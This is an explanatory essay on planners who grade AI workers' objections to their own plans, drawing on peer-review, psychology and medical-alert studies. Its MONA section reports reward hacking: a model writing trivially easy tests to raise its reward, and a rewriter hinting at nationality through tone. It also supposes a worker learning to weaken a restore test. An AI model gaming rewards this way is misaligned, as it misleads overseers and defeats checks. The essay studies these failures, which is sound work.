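# Conflict of interest when human planners grade objections to their own plans

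## Why would a plan's author be the one to grade objections to it?

A conflict of interest can arise when one person (the *planner*, or author) writes a plan, assigns each step to an AI system (a *worker*), and then grades the workers' objections. A worker may carry out its step or raise an *objection*, which is a claim, with reasons, that the step or the whole plan should change. The planner's decision to accept or reject the objection is the *verdict*. It settles what happens to the plan, and a developer can also use it as a grade when training the worker. If planners tend to reject sound criticism of their own work, training on their verdicts passes that tendency on to the workers. Little research covers this exact arrangement, so most of the evidence comes from similar cases.

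Suppose a planner writes an eight-step plan to move a company's customer records to a new database. The first four steps are to build the new database, copy the records, compare the two sets and switch the company's software over. Step 5 is to delete the old tables. Step 6 is a restore test, in which a worker checks that the records can be recovered by loading a backup into an empty database. Steps 7 and 8 are cleanup. The worker assigned step 5 objects that the restore test should come first, because a faulty backup won't help once the old tables are gone. The planner rejects the objection because a second copy of the records exists. The rejection is right if the planner is correct about the copy, but if the planner is sincerely mistaken, it blocks a suggestion that could have saved the data.

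### Outcome rewards and approval rewards

The developer could ignore the planner's opinion, wait to see how the migration goes, and reward the worker for a good result. That would be an *outcome reward*, one that depends on how the plan turned out. The case against it comes from the way reinforcement learning works. In this kind of training a system tries actions, receives a number (the reward) for them, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. In the ordinary form it learns a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the present reward plus all the rewards it can expect later:

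$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{\pi}\Big(r(s_i,\pi(s_i))+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big]\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$, $\pi$ is the policy, $r$ is the reward, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

When rewards are summed over time, later rewards count in favour of earlier actions, so training strengthens any early action that makes a later reward easier to get, including ones the designer would dislike. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking in *MONA*. In one of their experiments at Google DeepMind, a language model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. Its measured reward rose, but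 its code did badly on a separate set of good, held-out tests. Something similar could happen with the database plan. A worker rewarded when the migration finishes without a reported failure does better if the restore test is weak or missing, so it could learn to raise objections that would weaken or remove the test.

A worker given only a single step can still learn to steer the next one. In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, and the decision was based only on the rewritten text. The team had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. When they rewarded the rewriter according to what a separate decision-maker, which was not being trained, did with the text, the rewriter learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary.

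The remedy that Farquhar and colleagues propose is *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA). *Myopic training* rewards each action at once and never for its later consequences, which amounts to setting $\gamma$ to zero. A worker trained only that way might have no foresight at all, so an overseer supplies some:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{\pi}\big(r^{I}(s_i,\pi(s_i))+r^{A}(s_i,\pi(s_i))\big)$$

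The immediate reward $r^{I}$ measures what the action achieves immediately. The *approval reward* $r^{A}$ is the overseer's estimate, made when the worker acts, of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. The team prove that an agent trained on the sum of these two rewards has an incentive to influence its present situation and rewards, but not future situations or rewards. It can still learn far-sighted behaviour, but only where the overseer understands why that behaviour is useful.

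Raising a concern about step 5 moves no records, so the immediate reward is close to zero. Almost all of the worker's reward for objecting therefore comes from the second term, which the overseer chooses.

The overseer has to base approval on a prediction. Approval based on the observed result would be an outcome reward again, and the loan experiment tested approval constructed that way. Farquhar and colleagues otherwise leave the source of approval open. They mention human scores, a model that imitates such scores, AI reviewers applying written principles, and even a prediction market or a commissioned research project. They also suggest that the agent could explain its action before the overseer grades it, which is close to what an objecting worker does, but they warn that explanations may make undeserved approval easier to win. The method does not require the overseer to be the person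 who wrote the plan.

MONA therefore depends heavily on the overseer. It does not stop an agent from pleasing its grader within a single action (flattery is the standard example), and the 2025 paper advised against using it on the systems of that time, because it sacrifices some performance and the risks were still limited. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines approval quality in a toy grid game where an agent can block a camera to score twice. In the original team's published data, agents under ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5% of the time, while agents under MONA with perfect approval never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best version still produced no cheating, but its agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath interprets the shortfall as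 a sign of too little training, which is plausible because the runs were short. No human graded anything in either set of experiments and no agent raised an objection, so the results support approval rewards in general but don't show who should give them.

### Two acts in one answer

By answering the worker, the planner usually both decides whether step 5 will wait for the restore test and grades the objection.

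Someone with authority over the plan must decide how to respond to an objection, and must do so promptly because the worker is waiting. The grade affects how workers behave in future. Grading requires no authority over this plan and can wait a week, provided the grader considers only what was knowable when the worker objected.

The decision about the plan can also differ from the grade the objection deserves. Suppose the worker had asked for a delay because another program still reads the old tables, and this was false. The planner might delay the deletion anyway because the engineer who runs restore tests is free that morning, but the objection would still deserve a poor grade. Conversely, a planner with an hour left before a deadline might keep the original order and record that the objection had merit. So a planner could keep full control of the plan while someone else graded the objections.

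In practice, the planner both decides on the objection and grades it, mostly for practical reasons. The planner is there when the objection arrives and has to read it anyway to decide, so grading it takes little extra work. The planner also often knows things that an outsider would have to ask about, such as the second copy.

Software that already learns from its users' verdicts shows how much the cost of separate reviewers matters. The Tab model in Cursor's code editor proposes a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain and two colleagues at the company (2025) explain how those keystrokes become rewards. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero, so a suggestion is worth showing only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The model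 handled over 400 million requests a day, and paying a reviewer to look at each suggestion would be unworkable at that volume. With users' responses as the reward, Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar use of users' responses to train Cursor's coding agent.

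Accepting a suggested edit is the closest parallel in use to the planner's verdict, because the programmer changes the code and grades the model with the same keystroke. The parallel is weaker in what people are grading, since a suggested edit mostly continues what the programmer was doing, whereas an objection tells the author that something in the plan is wrong. A higher acceptance rate also shows only that users accepted more of the suggestions they saw, not that the suggestions were correct.

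### A conflict that needs no dishonesty

James Madison wrote in *Federalist 10* (1787) that nobody may judge a case in which they have a stake, since self-interest is certain to bias their judgement and might well corrupt their integrity too. The risk of bias is enough reason to worry when planners grade objections to their own plans.

The modern definition that fits best comes from medicine. In 2009 an Institute of Medicine committee, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, defined a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is whatever the role exists to serve, such as a patient's welfare. Secondary interests include money, professional advancement and "recognition for personal achievement", and the committee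 regards most of them as legitimate in themselves. Under this definition, a conflict exists even if the secondary interest has no effect in a given case. The person may also be influenced without noticing it. Finding a conflict is a judgement about the situation and implies nothing about the person's character.

When a planner grades an objection, the primary interest is in reaching a verdict that matches the objection's merits. The secondary interests are the wish to have written a good plan, the wish for others to think so, and the wish to finish on time. All three are respectable, and all three favour rejecting the objection. The Institute's definition does not fit planners perfectly, because its committee was writing about doctors, researchers and drug companies, and accepted that rules on conflicts mostly deal with money, which is easier to measure than pride. Rodwin (2018), in *Conflicts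 of Interest in Medicine*, objects to the definition itself, arguing that law and public policy already had a clear one and that the Institute's wording strays from it. The Institute's broader wording is more useful here, because a planner is not usually paid for rejecting an objection.

The people a decision affects often cannot tell whether it was sound, and those who can tell may only be able to after the damage has happened. The National Academies committee gave this answer to doctors who wanted people to judge their decisions and ignore their position. It also applies to a planner who asks people to look only at the verdicts, because nobody learns that the second copy is missing until somebody tries to use it.

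By definition, a conflict of interest creates a risk of bias. Only measurement can show whether planners who grade objections to their own plans are biased heavily, slightly or not at all.

### The four possible results

Measuring how well planners grade objections requires a standard that does not depend on the planner's opinion. An objection is *valid* if a well-informed, disinterested judge would accept it based on what could be known at the time. The planner can accept or reject an objection, and the objection can be valid or invalid, so each verdict has one of four results.

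| | Planner accepts | Planner rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid objection** | The plan improves and the worker earns a deserved reward | *False rejection*: the fault stays in the plan and the worker gets a bad grade for finding it |
| **Invalid objection** | *False acceptance*: the plan gets worse, or at least slower, and the worker earns a reward for a mistake | The plan stands and the worker gets a deserved bad grade |

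The *false rejection rate* is the share of valid objections that the grader rejects, and the *false acceptance rate* is the share of invalid objections that the grader accepts. Both differ from the share of all verdicts that are wrong. Suppose workers raise 100 objections, of which 20 are valid, and the planner rejects 8 of those 20 and accepts 4 of the other 80. The false rejection rate is 40% and the false acceptance rate is 5%. Yet the planner has decided 88 of the 100 cases correctly, compared with 80 if they had rejected every objection unread, and only 8 of the 84 rejections were mistakes.

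In the database example, the validity of the worker's objection depends on what was "knowable at the time". If there is no second copy, the objection is valid even if the migration goes smoothly and nobody ever misses the old tables, because checking the backup storage would have shown the gap. If the copy exists, the objection is invalid, even though the worker asked a sensible question and couldn't have known about the copy. The planner gives the same honest answer in both cases, and the worker receives the same bad grade. The only way to tell the two cases apart is to check whether the copy exists.

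People do skip that check. On 31 January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, wiped the main database's data directory, thinking it was the standby's. The engineer stopped the command a second or two later, but about 300 GB had already gone. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) reports that when staff looked for the daily backups, the storage was empty. The backup program was a version too old for the database, so it stopped with an error, and the mail system had been rejecting the warnings. The company had never switched on disk snapshots for its database servers, because staff assumed that the other backups were sufficient. They recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer had made about six hours earlier for unrelated work, but lost changes affecting roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. GitLab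 concluded that the backups weren't regularly tested because nobody was responsible for testing them. The case shows that a whole team can believe in good faith in a backup that doesn't exist. It isn't evidence of bias, because nobody had raised an objection beforehand for a planner to reject.

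## Do authors judge criticism of their own work more harshly than others do?

Authors probably judge criticism of their own work more harshly than outsiders do. The evidence comes from academic authors, people solving logic problems and managers appraising staff, so it indicates the likely direction of planners' bias but not their false rejection rate.

### Authors grading the reviews of their papers

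Academic peer review offers the closest comparison. Several reviewers write down the strengths and faults of a paper submitted to a conference and recommend accepting or rejecting it. An unfavourable review resembles an objection because it gives reasons for its criticism. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) asked people to grade reviews from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. The graders included 3,429 authors, who graded the reviews of up to two of their own papers. Another 4,311 people graded reviews of papers they had not written. They were fellow reviewers, the meta-reviewers who supervise reviewers, and outside researchers with relevant expertise. The scale ran from 1 to 7, where 3 meant "fair", 4 "good" and 5 "very good".

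Authors gave higher scores to reviews that were kinder to their papers, while the other graders' scores showed no strong trend either way. Five earlier studies, published between 2002 and 2021, had found the same pattern among authors. They had not ruled out the possibility that unfavourable reviews really were worse. Goldberg and colleagues tried to rule it out by comparing pairs of reviews, one recommending acceptance and one recommending rejection, that met three conditions:

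- The same author had graded both reviews, and both were of the same paper.
- The longer review was at most 1.5 times the length of the shorter one, because graders tend to prefer longer reviews even when the extra text is padding.
- At least two non-authors had graded each review, and their average scores for the two reviews were within one point of each other.

This left 418 pairs. For each pair $i$, let $x_i^{A}$ be the author's score for the review recommending acceptance and $x_i^{R}$ the score for the one recommending rejection. The team calculated

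$$\tau=\frac{1}{418}\sum_{i=1}^{418}\Big(\mathbb{I}(x_i^{A}>x_i^{R})+0.5\,\mathbb{I}(x_i^{A}=x_i^{R})\Big)$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The result is the probability that an author scores the favourable review higher, with ties split evenly. It would be 0.5 if the recommendation made no difference, and it came to 0.82, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 to 0.85. In a 2025 conference abstract, Goldberg and colleagues give the average scores as 4.65 for favourable reviews and 3.24 for unfavourable ones, a gap of 1.41 points. In the language of the grading form, authors thought the unfavourable reviews were little better than "fair" and the favourable ones were between "good" and "very good".

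Nobody assigned favourable and unfavourable reviews at random, so something other than bias could explain part of the gap. The matching may have left some difference in quality, but even if outsiders had scored every unfavourable review a full point lower, the most the matching allowed, about 0.4 points of the gap would remain. Two outsiders' scores are a rough guide to quality, but the errors should mostly cancel out because outsiders showed no strong preference for favourable reviews.

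A more serious possibility is that authors know things outsiders don't. An author can see that a reviewer has misread a proof, just as the planner in the database example may know about a second copy of the records. If reviewers who recommend rejection misread papers more often, they deserve some of their low scores. That could help explain why authors scored unfavourable reviews 1.12 points lower, on a five-point scale, for understanding the paper. But authors also scored these reviews 0.97 points lower for coverage, which the form defined as whether the review commented on the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, and on its strengths and weaknesses. Anyone can check that by reading the review, so private knowledge is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

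Participants volunteered and knew they were in an experiment. Comparing two scores from the same author removes the effect of people who grade everything harshly, but authors who resented a particular review may have been more eager to take part. Authors marked critics down even though the scores had no consequences for the reviewers or the papers. A planner has more at stake, because accepting an objection can mean reworking the plan and missing a deadline, and this could strengthen the bias. Higher stakes could also weaken it because, as Goldberg and colleagues point out, people may put more effort into grading when the grades matter.

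The 1.41-point gap cannot be converted into a false rejection rate. Authors graded whole reviews, while a planner accepts or rejects a single claim, and an author can give a review 3 out of 7 and still correct the mistake it identified. Nobody checked whether the criticisms were right. The comparison also doesn't show whether authors marked criticism down or praise up, which matters because a planner grades only objections. The two averages lie on either side of 4, the median score among all graders, which suggests they may have done both.

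Authors also varied more in leniency than other graders did. Goldberg and colleagues fitted a model that separates the quality of a review from each grader's general leniency. Among authors, the variance in leniency was 0.78 times the variance in review quality, compared with about 0.45 times among the other groups. Some of this variation may reflect how kindly reviewers had treated each author's paper. Even so, the variation is a reason to doubt that one average figure would describe every planner.

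Some people who run or study peer review already try to work around the problem. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) cites the NeurIPS result and proposes that authors grade a review after reading its favourable parts, before seeing the criticisms and score. That wouldn't help a planner, because an objection has no favourable part to show first. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) describes a radio observatory in Chile where researchers applying for telescope time review one another's proposals. Earlier surveys asked applicants about the reviews of their own proposals while showing them the rank each reviewer had given, and the paper warns that a poor rank may have influenced the answers. For a later round, the observatory asked reviewers to grade ten randomly chosen reviews of other people's proposals, with the ranks hidden. The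 change shows that the organisers took the risk seriously, but it doesn't measure the bias.

Developers have begun using authors' reactions to evaluate criticism written by AI. *GoodPoint* (2026) used 3,000 papers from ICLR, another machine learning conference, to train a model that predicts how authors will respond to feedback. The predicted response serves as a proxy for whether the feedback is valid. A separate language model first screens the feedback for accuracy and other qualities, because the predictor learned only from feedback written by people. But if authors undervalue unfavourable feedback, a model that accurately predicts their responses will undervalue it too.

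### Checking one's own argument and someone else's

A planner answering an objection has to weigh the worker's argument against their own. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested whether people judge their own arguments and other people's by the same standard. They showed participants their own arguments presented as a stranger's.

In the first experiment, 237 people in the United States worked online through five short logic problems, each with one premise left unstated. For each problem they chose one of five answers and explained their choice. They then saw each problem again with a reminder of their answer, plus a different answer and an argument for it, supposedly from another participant. They could change their answer if the argument persuaded them.

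For one problem, the experimenters presented participants' own answers and arguments as someone else's. A participant who had chosen A read that they had chosen B and that another participant had chosen A. The reasons given for A were the ones they had written themselves a few minutes earlier. Among the participants who didn't notice, 56% rejected their own argument and kept the answer falsely attributed to them.

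Participants were fairly good at telling which of their own arguments to reject. They rejected 66% of those for wrong answers, but only 41% of those for right ones. The proportion of participants with the correct answer rose from 41% to 62%.

That improvement might have come just from seeing the problem a second time, so in a second experiment 174 people gave a quick answer first and then wrote an argument for it, with the option of changing their answer. Only 23 people changed their answer to the key problem and 141 kept it, and those who had started with a wrong answer were not reliably more likely to change. When the experimenters later presented the written arguments as a stranger's, people who didn't notice that the arguments were their own rejected 58% of them, including 69% of those for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones. Reading an argument as an opponent's thus exposed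 its faults much more than writing it had.

These percentages leave out everyone who said afterwards that they had noticed the swap, which was 53% of participants in the first experiment and 46% in the second. Excluding them made sense, because people who recognise their own argument don't think they are judging a stranger's. But participants who had answered correctly noticed the swap more often than those who had answered wrongly (64% compared with 41% in the first experiment, and 61% compared with 30% in the second). The remaining participants had therefore done worse on the problem than the full group, and may have written weaker arguments. The science blogger Neuroskeptic (2015), in a post also titled *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, suggests that some of them weren't paying much attention.

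The 56% and 58% therefore don't describe people in general. Of everyone tested, 60 of 237 participants (25%) in the first experiment and 50 of 174 (29%) in the second unknowingly rejected their own argument. This problem has less effect on the finding that participants were better at detecting wrong answers, because that comparison includes only people who missed the swap.

The swap also changed two things at once, since participants were wrong about both who had written the argument and which answer they had chosen. Trouche and colleagues consider the second more important. They think people check an argument loosely when they agree with its conclusion and closely when they disagree, and that people nearly always agree with the conclusions of their own arguments.

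This partly helps the worker in the database example. The planner disagrees with the objection and so is likely to examine it closely, which tends to favour sound objections. But the planner may accept their own reply, "There is a second copy", without checking whether the copy exists, because the reply supports a conclusion they already hold.

The experiments also give rough versions of the two error rates, if we count the supposed stranger's argument as an objection and call it valid when it supports the right answer. The false rejection rate was 41% in the first experiment and 43% in the second, and the false acceptance rate was 34% and 31%. These rates are weak evidence about planners. No disinterested graders judged the same arguments, so the errors may reflect the difficulty of the problems rather than loyalty to an answer. The participants had also spent only minutes on answers that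 mattered little to them, whereas a planner may have worked on a plan for weeks.

### Standing by an earlier choice

A planner has already committed to an order of steps by the time an objection arrives. Psychologists call the tendency to stand by an earlier decision despite later evidence against it *escalation of commitment*. Several experiments have looked for this tendency in managers' appraisals of their staff.

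Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman (1982) had 298 business students evaluate a promoted employee after reading two years of disappointing performance data. One group had chosen whom to promote from three candidates, and the other had been told that somebody else made the choice. The students who had chosen the employee gave better ratings. They also recommended larger pay rises and forecast higher sales, according to *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Angelovski, Brandts and Solà, 2015). Like an objection, the disappointing data suggested that an earlier decision was a mistake. Both groups saw the same data, so inside knowledge can't explain the difference between them, though it might with the NeurIPS authors. However, the employee was fictional and the students had nothing at stake.

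Schoorman followed this up in 1988 with supervisors in a large public organisation who were appraising their real employees. As Angelovski and colleagues describe the results, supervisors who had taken part in a hiring decision and agreed with it rated the employee higher than supervisors who had taken no part did. Supervisors who had opposed the hiring gave lower ratings, though this effect was weaker. The setting is more realistic, but the study had no outside standard of performance. Supervisors may have favoured good candidates and opposed poor ones, in which case some of the difference was deserved.

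Later experiments mostly support the finding that people overrate their own choices. In *Bias in performance ratings* (2008), 210 people chose one of two candidates for a sales job, and in a later session rated the candidate they had chosen, the one they had rejected or a third person. They overrated the candidate they had chosen but did not underrate the one they had rejected. In *Selective Attention as a Determinant of Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluation Judgments*, Kramer and Maas (2020) found that people gave higher ratings to employees they had recommended for promotion than to those they had advised against promoting, but this difference could come from overrating the first group, underrating the second or both.

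Angelovski and colleagues added an outside standard, which the earlier studies lacked. In each session at a university in Barcelona, managers read six candidates' answers to a personality questionnaire and picked one to hire. Each manager then received three employees: the one they had picked, one they had passed over, and one who had been theirs from the start. The employees answered two open questions about a business case, and the manager graded the answers out of 100, knowing who had written each one. Three outside graders experienced in marking such work graded the same answers without knowing who had written them. In the basic version, managers earned a fixed sum, but their grades determined the employees' pay.

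| Employee | Manager's average grade | Outside graders' average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked by the manager | 72.0 | 56.0 | +16.0 |
| Passed over by the manager | 62.3 | 56.2 | +6.1 |
| With the manager from the start | 65.0 | 59.9 | +5.1 |

Managers graded everyone generously, but were much more generous to the employees they had picked. This favouritism disappeared in two other versions of the experiment, one in which managers' own pay rose with the outside graders' scores for their team, and one in which managers had done the task themselves before grading it. In both, managers instead tended to mark down the employee they had passed over, although the evidence for this was weak (one-sided p-values of 0.06 and 0.07). Angelovski and colleagues still report a bias in a fourth version, in which managers earned more the closer their grades came to the outside graders'.

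Among the 30 managers who had done the task themselves, those who did better were more biased, perhaps because they trusted their original choice more. In the first three versions, employees who had been with the manager from the start also favoured the newcomer the manager had picked, though they had no part in the hiring. A reviewer who knows what the planner thinks of an objection could also favour the planner's view.

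The employee the manager picked corresponds to the plan, and the one passed over corresponds to an alternative the planner considered and rejected. If the planner had considered running the restore test before deleting the old tables and decided against it, the worker's objection would bring back a rejected option. The experiments give better evidence that people overrate what they chose than that they underrate what they turned down. But overrating the plan is enough to make a planner wrongly reject a valid objection, because the planner has to choose between keeping the plan and changing it. A planner who thinks too highly of step 5 will keep it even after reading the objection fairly.

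The comparison with managers rating their own hires may exaggerate the problem, because a planner can accept an objection to one step and keep the rest of the plan, whereas a manager who gives a recent hire a poor rating admits that the whole choice was a mistake.

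## How often is an author's rejection of an automated objection wrong?

A planner who rejects most objections may be protecting the plan or may be receiving a lot of bad objections. Suppose workers raise 100 objections, ten of them valid, and the planner accepts ten. The planner could have accepted all the valid objections or rejected all of them, and the rejection rate would be 90% either way. Finding out how often the planner is wrong therefore requires someone else to judge the objections one by one.

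Medical researchers have done this with drug alerts. When a doctor orders a drug, the prescribing software checks the order against a list of rules and warns the doctor of possible problems, such as a dangerous interaction with something the patient already takes. The doctor can change the order or *override* the alert and keep the order. Researchers later review a sample of overrides and judge whether each was appropriate.

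A doctor who overrides an alert rejects an objection to their own decision, as does a planner who dismisses an objection to their own plan. The comparison is otherwise loose. A prescription takes far less time to write than a plan, so the doctor has less invested in it. The software applies fixed rules, whereas a worker would give reasons specific to the plan. Nobody in these studies trained the software on the doctors' responses.

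### Overridden drug alerts

In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), Slight, Seger and colleagues examined alerts about drug interactions at 36 primary care practices linked to two teaching hospitals in Boston. Over three years the software displayed 24,849 alerts about interactions likely to cause serious injury. The hospitals had already adjusted the rules to reduce false alarms. Prescribers accepted 40% of the alerts and overrode the rest. A physician and a pharmacist reviewed 496 of the overrides and judged 338 (68.2%) appropriate. Many of the other 158 left patients taking combinations that can damage the heart or cause a sharp fall in blood pressure.

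The same practices had alerts for patients with weak kidneys, who can be harmed by drugs or doses that are safe for other people. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) found that prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 such alerts. The reviewers read each patient's recent kidney results, notes and medication history, and judged only 85 of 289 sampled overrides (29.4%) appropriate.

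Results vary just as widely elsewhere. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, in which prescribers overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. The share of overrides that were appropriate ranged from 29.4%, in the kidney study, to 100%. For drug-interaction alerts alone, it ranged from 0% to 95%.

Some of this variation comes from the reviewers' standards. Poly and colleagues include an analysis by Nanji and colleagues that appears to use the same interaction alerts as the Boston study, since both cover the same three years and have an override rate of 60.2%. Its reviewers judged 12% of the interaction overrides appropriate, compared with 68.2% in the Boston study. Standards matter for plans too, because two well-informed outsiders could disagree about whether a worker's objection was valid.

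A doctor who overrides an alert doesn't always disagree with it. In the interaction study, prescribers had to choose a reason for each override, and in 302 of the 496 cases they accepted that the risk was real by choosing "will monitor as recommended" or "will adjust dose as recommended". Slight and colleagues then checked the patients' records. Of 121 appropriate overrides where the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient, they found that monitoring followed in only 43 (35.5%). Of 35 where the prescriber had promised to adjust the dose, an adjustment or suitable monitoring followed in 21.

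In the database example, a planner could likewise reject the objection by keeping step 5 where it is and promising to check the backup separately. Anyone reading the verdict later would see a rejection with a sensible reason, but would have to look for the check itself to learn whether the planner had dealt with the problem.

### Converting overrides into a false rejection rate

The false rejection rate is the share of valid alerts that prescribers overrode. It can't be calculated from the share of overrides that were inappropriate without also knowing how many valid alerts prescribers accepted.

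Let $O$ be the number of overridden alerts and $A$ the number of accepted ones. Let $w$ be the share of overrides that were inappropriate, and $v$ the share of accepted alerts that were valid. If we treat an inappropriate override as the rejection of a valid alert, then

$$\text{false rejection rate}=\frac{Ow}{Ow+Av}$$

The Boston studies reviewed only overrides, so they did not measure $v$. The simplest assumption is that every accepted alert was valid, so $v = 1$. For drug interactions, 31.9% of the 14,966 overrides, or about 4,770, were rejections of valid alerts. Adding the 9,883 accepted alerts gives about 14,650 valid alerts, so about 32.5% of valid alerts were rejected.

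| | Drug interactions | Kidney alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Overridden alerts ($O$) | 14,966 | 3,221 |
| Accepted alerts ($A$) | 9,883 | 899 |
| Sampled overrides judged inappropriate ($w$) | 158 of 496 (31.9%) | 204 of 289 (70.6%) |
| False rejection rate if all accepted alerts were valid | 32.5% | 71.7% |
| False rejection rate if half of them were valid | 49.1% | 83.5% |

Both estimates depend on the reviewers' standard. If only 12% of the interaction overrides were appropriate, as Nanji and colleagues' reviewers judged, the first estimate would rise from 32.5% to 57%.

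The calculation also assumes that the sampled overrides were typical, which they probably weren't. Slight and colleagues took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, leaving out anyone who had received fewer than 20 alerts. People who override almost every alert may do so less carefully. If the share of inappropriate overrides across all prescribers were half that in the sample, the false rejection rate would be 19%.

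The kidney study allows a partial check on this, because about a third of its sample came from prescribers outside the 25 most frequent overriders. Reviewers judged 28.4% of the frequent overriders' decisions appropriate and 31.6% of the others', so choosing frequent overriders made little difference within the sample. But the sample included only prescribers who had received more than 20 alerts, which excluded 544 of the 584 in the study. Those 544 overrode 70% of their alerts on average, while the other 40 overrode 90.5%. The 71.7% in the table therefore combines an override rate for all 584 prescribers with judgements about a small group. The same calculation gives 87% for the 40 alone, and 62% for the 544 if their overrides were inappropriate just as often.

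Assuming that every accepted alert was valid pushes the estimate the other way. If prescribers accepted some invalid alerts, there were fewer valid alerts in total, and the valid alerts they rejected made up a larger share of that total. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, tested the assumption in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. They reviewed 200 alerts that the software had logged as overridden and 182 it had logged as accepted. Only 7.7% of the accepted alerts were valid, compared with 7% of the overridden ones.

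In many of those acceptances, doctors cancelled the order and then placed the same one again within 48 hours. Once Park and colleagues counted these cases as overrides, at most 27 accepted alerts remained. Of these, 13 were valid, or about half, which is why the table includes a row for that value.

The reviewers in Seoul judged the alerts as well as the responses, so their results give a false rejection rate directly. Only 28 of the 382 alerts were valid, and doctors overrode 15 of those, a rate of 54%. Yet the doctors responded appropriately to 92.4% of all the alerts, because most alerts deserved to be overridden. The 54% is very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for 28 alerts runs from about 36% to 70% and the reviewers agreed only moderately on which alerts were valid. The team also deliberately chose types of alert that doctors often overrode. Still, the example shows why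 an audit sample of a planner's verdicts should include acceptances as well as rejections.

These rates cover every kind of mistake, including those unrelated to a doctor's loyalty to their own decision. A doctor may override a valid alert because they are in a hurry, or because the last twenty alerts were useless. Researchers call the second problem *alert fatigue*, and it is understandable when more than nine in ten alerts are invalid, as in the Seoul sample. To isolate the bias, a study would need disinterested doctors to answer the same alerts under the same conditions, much as outsiders graded the same reviews as the NeurIPS authors. None of these studies made that comparison.

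In the kidney study, reviewers judged about 35% of the overrides on renewed prescriptions appropriate, compared with about 5% of those on new prescriptions. This is a hint that attachment to earlier decisions didn't cause most of the errors, since we might expect attachment to make doctors' judgement worse on renewals. But it doesn't rule out attachment, because doctors have a real reason to continue a drug that a patient has already taken safely.

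### Language-model alerts at Penda Health

Alerts written by a language model are closer to a worker's objections, because the model can respond to the details of a case. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a tool of this kind called AI Consult at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. The clinicians were mostly clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year internship. Whenever a clinician finished an important part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, OpenAI's GPT-4o model checked it and returned one of three colours:

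- Green meant no concerns.
- Yellow meant moderate concerns, which the clinician could choose whether to read.
- Red meant a safety-critical problem. A pop-up gave the model's reasoning and a suggested action, and the clinician had to acknowledge it before continuing.

A clinician could acknowledge a red alert and still leave the decision unchanged. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the model ran in the background, and the software stored the alerts it would have displayed. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits between late January and mid-April 2025.

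Penda's managers tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one part of the record still had a red alert at the end. At first the rate was 35–40% both for clinicians with the tool and for those without it, though it should have been much lower for those with the tool if they had been acting on the alerts. Penda's staff had reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound.

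Pride may have played some part, but there were more ordinary explanations. When many clinicians used the tool at once, its responses arrived too late to be useful. Some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), clinicians also often ignored red alerts because they didn't know how important they were. Earlier testing had shown that clinicians felt uncomfortable taking back next steps they had already explained to a patient. A planner who has already announced a migration schedule could feel the same discomfort.

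Penda's engineers brought the average response time below three seconds. From March, respected colleagues coached clinicians on using the tool, and managers sent each clinician their own left-in-red rate and its rank among their peers' rates. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. Penda made these changes close together and for everyone who had the tool, so the results can't show how much each contributed. Among the clinicians who left the most alerts in red, the rate rose again towards the end of the study.

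A falling rate might only mean that clinicians had learned to satisfy the software, especially as Penda was ranking them on it. As an independent check, a panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing that the tool existed. From March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 31.8% fewer errors in taking the patient's history than those without it, 10.3% fewer in ordering tests, 16.0% fewer in diagnosis and 12.7% fewer in treatment. During the first month, when clinicians were acting on fewer alerts, the reductions were only 6.4% for diagnosis and 4.3% for treatment, too small to distinguish from chance.

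The panel saw only written records, so better note-taking could explain part of the improvement. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

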